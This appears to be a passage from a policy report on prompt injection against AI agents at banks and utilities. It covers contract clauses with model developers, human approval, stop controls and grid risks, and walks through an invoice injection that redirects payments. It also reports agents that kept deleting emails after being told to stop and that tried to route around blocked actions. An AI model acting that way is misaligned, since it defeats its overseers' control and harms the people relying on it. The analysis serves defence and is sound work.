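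Another of the bank's suppliers makes the software that extracts text from the document when it enters the bank's systems. A contract could require that supplier to remove, or at least flag, text that a human reader wouldn't see. That would catch white text on a white background, but not a false account number printed in plain view.

### What developers' published terms offer

Banks already struggle to get the contract terms DORA requires. Katten finds that many older contracts lack clauses on audits, subcontracting and exit, and that negotiations are hardest with suppliers that DORA doesn't bind directly. Banks and suppliers often disagree about whose standard terms to start from.

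A customer of OpenAI, one large developer, would start from its published terms. Its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in effect since January 2026, supplements the main services agreement and makes OpenAI's Irish company the contracting party for European customers. The descriptions in the table come from *OpenAI Data Processing Addendum* and *OpenAI Business Terms*, two summaries on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

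| What the bank wants | What the summaries describe | What is missing for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A right to verify how OpenAI handles personal data | A right to examine how the model resists injection |
| Notice of incidents | Prompt notice of personal data breaches | Notice of a new attack that works on the model |
| Notice of changes | A right to leave over a new subcontractor that handles personal data | A right to object to a new model version |
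| Exit | Return or deletion of the customer's data | A copy of the model, or time to test another |
| Compensation | Liability capped by reference to the past 12 months' spending | Cover for a loss much larger than the bill |

The audit right may not let customers inspect OpenAI directly. ConductAtlas advises them to find out whether they would have to rely on certificates instead, and warns that financial firms may need more than the addendum provides.

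A bank that rented the model directly might have spent 20,000 euros on it in the past year. If OpenAI's liability were capped at that amount, the bank would bear at least 76,000 euros of its 96,000 euro loss, and OpenAI might not be liable at all. An older copy of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the customer responsible for "all activities that occur under its Account", which seems to include actions triggered by injected instructions. The agreement also forbids reverse engineering, so a bank planning to send thousands of hostile test invoices would be wise to get written permission first.

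These are standard terms from a single company, and a large bank can probably negotiate better ones privately. The law firm Goodwin, which has represented service providers in such negotiations, expects banks to become more demanding. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* notes that the July statement imposes no new legal obligations on developers, but advises them to prepare for detailed questions about how they develop and deploy models, and about the models' "limitations and failure modes". Injection rates would be an obvious subject. Goodwin also tells suppliers to hold banks to DORA's proportionality principle, so a small bank with a low-risk agent may get fewer concessions.

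### The developers' side

A developer can reasonably argue that it doesn't control what its customers connect to the model. The same model might draft emails for one bank and release payments for another, and only the second bank could have withheld permission to change payee details. The developer also cannot know whether a supplier has really changed banks.

Some terms banks want would be costly or risky for developers. Keeping old versions available takes computing power and leaves weaker models in use. Publishing the exact wording of successful attacks would help criminals. A developer that had to give a month's notice of every change couldn't respond quickly to newly discovered attacks.

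Separate audits by hundreds of banks would also be wasteful, particularly because an auditor can't find injection weaknesses by reading a model's internal numbers. Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses* reprints a DORA standard that lets banks use pooled audits and pooled tests where appropriate. Fifty banks could pay for one thorough injection test of a model, and each would then need to test only its own agent's tools and permissions.

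These are good reasons to make banks responsible for permissions and payment checks, but weaker reasons to let developers change a model without notice or withhold test results. Only the developer knows when the model has changed, and it is in the best position to test a new version before customers use it.

### Clauses that would help

A usable set of standard clauses could be short:

- **Version pinning.** The developer keeps each version available for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and the software company tells the bank which version the agent uses.
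- **Notice of changes.** The bank gets 30 days' notice of a new or retired version. Emergency changes to filters can take effect at once, with notice the same day.
- **Injection test results.** For each version, the developer discloses the success rate, the number of attempts and whether the attackers could adapt. It can keep the wording of the attacks confidential.
- **Permission to test.** The bank may attack its own agent without breaching the developer's terms.

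Thirty days should be enough, since a bank can run the 1,150 trials in the earlier example in about a day and use the rest of the month to fix any problems. The clauses would also have to apply through the software company, because the bank in Frankfurt has no contract with the developer.

Article 30(4) of DORA requires banks and suppliers to consider using standard contract clauses that public authorities have developed for particular services. An authority could therefore write clauses for language models without changing the law. The parties would only have to consider them, so a developer could still refuse. If developers refused the clauses even when the largest banks asked for them, that would be a strong argument for supervising the developers directly.

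## Whether human approval and stop controls limit the damage

Since nobody can rule out a successful prompt injection, a bank or utility also has to limit the damage one can do. It can have a person approve the agent's actions, have someone watch the agent and stop it if necessary, or set fixed limits that apply regardless of what anyone decides. The evidence is better for fixed limits than for approval, but fixed limits also have drawbacks.

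### Approval and monitoring in the OCC framework

The OCC framework, the optional guide for US bank examiners, describes two forms of human oversight. According to Morrison Foerster, "human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an action before it happens. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank may decide how closely to involve people based on the consequences of an error, the agent's autonomy, how reversible its actions are and how many it takes.

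These factors conflict for the payments agent. A completed transfer is hard to reverse, which favours approval, but if the agent makes 200 payments a day, a ten-minute phone call about each would take about 33 hours of staff time. Changes to suppliers' account numbers are much rarer. If there are two a day, the calls would take 20 minutes, so the bank could require approval for those changes and monitor everything else. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly matches oversight to the type of action and generally requires a preview or approval for high-impact ones.

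In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes a parliamentary committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act in the time available. A clerk who had to find a manager before suspending the payments agent would lack that power.

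*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual models of oversight were designed for classifiers, which give a person an output to consider. A loan officer can think about a credit score for an hour without making anything worse, but in that time the payments agent could send the attacker four more payments.

### How well people review an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of human approval. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

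Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers had less to lose than a clerk handling real money. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they don't simply accept everything.

People don't necessarily review an agent's actions more carefully when the stakes are high. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 65 developers working on safety-critical systems reported doing so more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers.

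*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the problem of the hidden paragraph. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced an error without any warning sign. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the faulty result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed errors that made an automatic check fail.

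Most participants did some extra checking, but they often checked the wrong thing. They might, for instance, rerun an example that the error didn't affect. A bank clerk could similarly confirm that a payment matches the invoice amount, which wouldn't reveal a false account number.

People without software backgrounds did somewhat better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants who were asked to approve or deny each action of a simulated assistant blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond its task, but about a third let it buy an airport lounge pass or read their bank transactions. Participants who instead set rules in advance blocked only about 40%. They mostly chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never", then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

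Reviewers can also trust AI too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one when choosing between applicants, and they often ignored advice that would have earned them more. Of these experiments, only this one included bank staff, but it involved lending and hiring choices, not payments or attackers.

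None of these studies tested payment clerks or control-room operators, so a bank can't use 13.6% as its own detection rate. Trained staff with clear procedures might do much better. But real attacks are rarer than the planted errors. A third of the programming tasks contained a hidden error, whereas four successful injections among 40,000 invoices would be one in 10,000.

Repeated approvals also add less protection than independent checks would. All 12 fraudulent payments go to the same false account, so a clerk who accepts it once will probably accept it again. If the clerk had an independent 13.6% chance of catching each payment, the chance of catching at least one would be 83%.

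Better approval requests would help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make the effects clear. The payments agent's request should show the old and new account numbers and where the new one came from. The clerk would still need to phone the supplier.

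### What a faster stop, a cap or a delay would save

The bank's exposure is simple to calculate:

exposure = payments per hour × value of each payment × hours until stopped

The original attack lasted three hours, so the loss is 4 × 8,000 × 3 = 96,000 euros. If someone stopped the agent after half an hour, the loss would be 4 × 8,000 × 0.5 = 16,000 euros. That half-hour has to include noticing the problem, deciding to act and cutting off the agent's access.

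An agent that makes 200 payments in an eight-hour day averages 25 an hour. At that rate, payments of 8,000 euros each would cost the bank 100,000 euros in half an hour, and the attacker may choose a faster rate. A fast stop therefore also needs a limit on the rate or total of payments.

The table compares some options, using invented limits and the original attack.

| Control | Loss | Cost in usefulness |
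|---|---|---|
| Stop after three hours | 96,000 euros | Little, but little protection |
| Stop after half an hour | 16,000 euros | Someone on duty whenever the agent runs; interruptions from false alarms |
| Cap of 20,000 euros per supplier per day | 16,000 euros on the first day | Staff must handle larger totals |
| 24-hour delay on payments to a changed account | Nothing if the bank discovers the fraud in time; otherwise up to 96,000 euros | Some genuine payments arrive a day late |
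| Block on a changed account until staff confirm it by phone | Nothing if they reach the real supplier | The same delay, or longer, plus staff time |

The cap blocks the third payment, which would bring the total to 24,000 euros. But the attacker could take another 16,000 euros the next day, or change the accounts of six suppliers and take 96,000 euros on the first day. A cap on the agent's total spending would limit both, but it has to leave room for ordinary work. If the agent normally pays out 600,000 euros a day, a daily cap of 650,000 euros would still allow a theft of 50,000 euros.

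A delay only helps if the bank uses the time to check the payment. The real supplier in the example took four weeks to complain, so waiting a day for a complaint would achieve nothing. Delaying only payments to newly changed accounts would cause little disruption. If 2 of the agent's 200 daily payments go to such accounts, the other 198 can proceed as usual.

The strongest argument for limiting what an agent can reach is that the limits work equally well late at night and after hundreds of approval requests, when a human reviewer may be tired. They also leave people with fewer decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a sandbox, which enforces such limits, cut permission requests by 84%.

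Limits need upkeep, however. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability. A bank would similarly need exceptions for unusually large bills, and an attacker could try to exploit those exceptions.

An automated reviewer needs less upkeep, but it relies on another model's judgement. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with the automated check on. The attackers developed those attacks against a different model, so the test doesn't show how the check would perform against someone who adapted to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

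### Switching the agent off

A stop control has to work outside the language model, because a typed order to stop is only more text for the model to interpret. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting emails despite an instruction to ask first, and continued when told to stop. The bank should therefore be able to suspend the agent's account and hold any queued payments.

Blocking a single action may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises the problem of an agent that finds another way after a user refuses permission. At Anthropic, an agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site, but the automated check blocked the attempt. If a transfer is blocked, the payments agent might likewise email a colleague to request it.

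The continuity rules deal more with keeping a service running than with how quickly to stop an agent. Besides the continuity duties in DORA and NIS2 described earlier, DORA's Article 12 requires banks to set recovery time objectives for their functions, and CIP-009 requires recovery plans for high- and medium-impact grid systems. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework suggests testing suspension, fallback processes and recovery for more consequential or autonomous agents. None of these rules sets a maximum time for stopping an agent.

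Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If the payments agent also released customers' payments, stopping it might leave people without their wages. Britain's rules on operational resilience address this kind of harm. Banks must identify their important business services, which are services to outside customers, and set an "impact tolerance" for each. This is the most disruption the service may suffer, expressed at least partly as a length of time. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

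Suppose a British bank sets a tolerance of four hours for disruption to customer payments and suspends the agent that processes them at 10:00. It has to restore the service by 14:00, even if it hasn't finished investigating. If the agent handles 600 payments an hour and a clerk can handle 20, the bank needs 30 clerks to replace it. A bank with only five clerks would be tempted to leave a suspect agent running.

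A disruption tolerance set only in hours doesn't limit theft, because an agent can pay an attacker without causing an outage. It does give the bank a reason to prepare a fallback, which makes it easier to stop the agent early. The bank could also stop only the dangerous part of the agent's work, by holding payments to recently changed accounts and letting the others go through.

A manual fallback depends on staff who still know how to do the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skill to oversee AI by practising the work, which AI now does instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a similar argument and calls on developers and firms to counteract the loss of skill. A bank could keep its clerks in practice by having them process invoices by hand one day a month, and it would also learn how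 many they can handle.

### Physical actions that nobody can undo

The exposure formula works for the payments agent because the loss grows with each payment and stops growing when the agent stops. But the maintenance agent could do all its damage with one change to a relay. NERC's test for important grid devices is whether misuse could cause harm within 15 minutes, so a stop that takes half an hour could come too late.

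The harm could also come long after the attack. A relay with the wrong setting might work normally for months and then fail to disconnect a line during a fault. Suspending the agent on the day of the attack wouldn't correct the setting. A bank can absorb a loss of 96,000 euros, but a worker's death can't be reversed, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace.

Stopping the agent could itself cause damage. If the utility cut the agent off halfway through updating a relay's software, the relay might be unable to protect the line. Engineers would have to define a safe state for each device and make sure the stop control returned the device to that state.

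Human approval has one advantage here because there are fewer changes to review. If the agent proposes three updates a week, an engineer can spend an hour on each. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors, compared with 17% for beginners. But there were only seven advanced programmers, and they still missed over 40% of the errors, which would be too many for changes that could black out a town.

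The utility therefore has more reason than the bank to use limits that don't depend on an engineer noticing a bad change. Conventional software could reject relay settings outside a range engineers had calculated, and allow changes to only one relay at a time. Bisa, writing in T&D World, recommends one-way gateways, hardware that lets data leave the control network but not enter it. With a gateway, a forged bulletin couldn't make the agent open a session on the workstation. But the agent also couldn't install an urgent security update overnight, so the utility would need an engineer on call.
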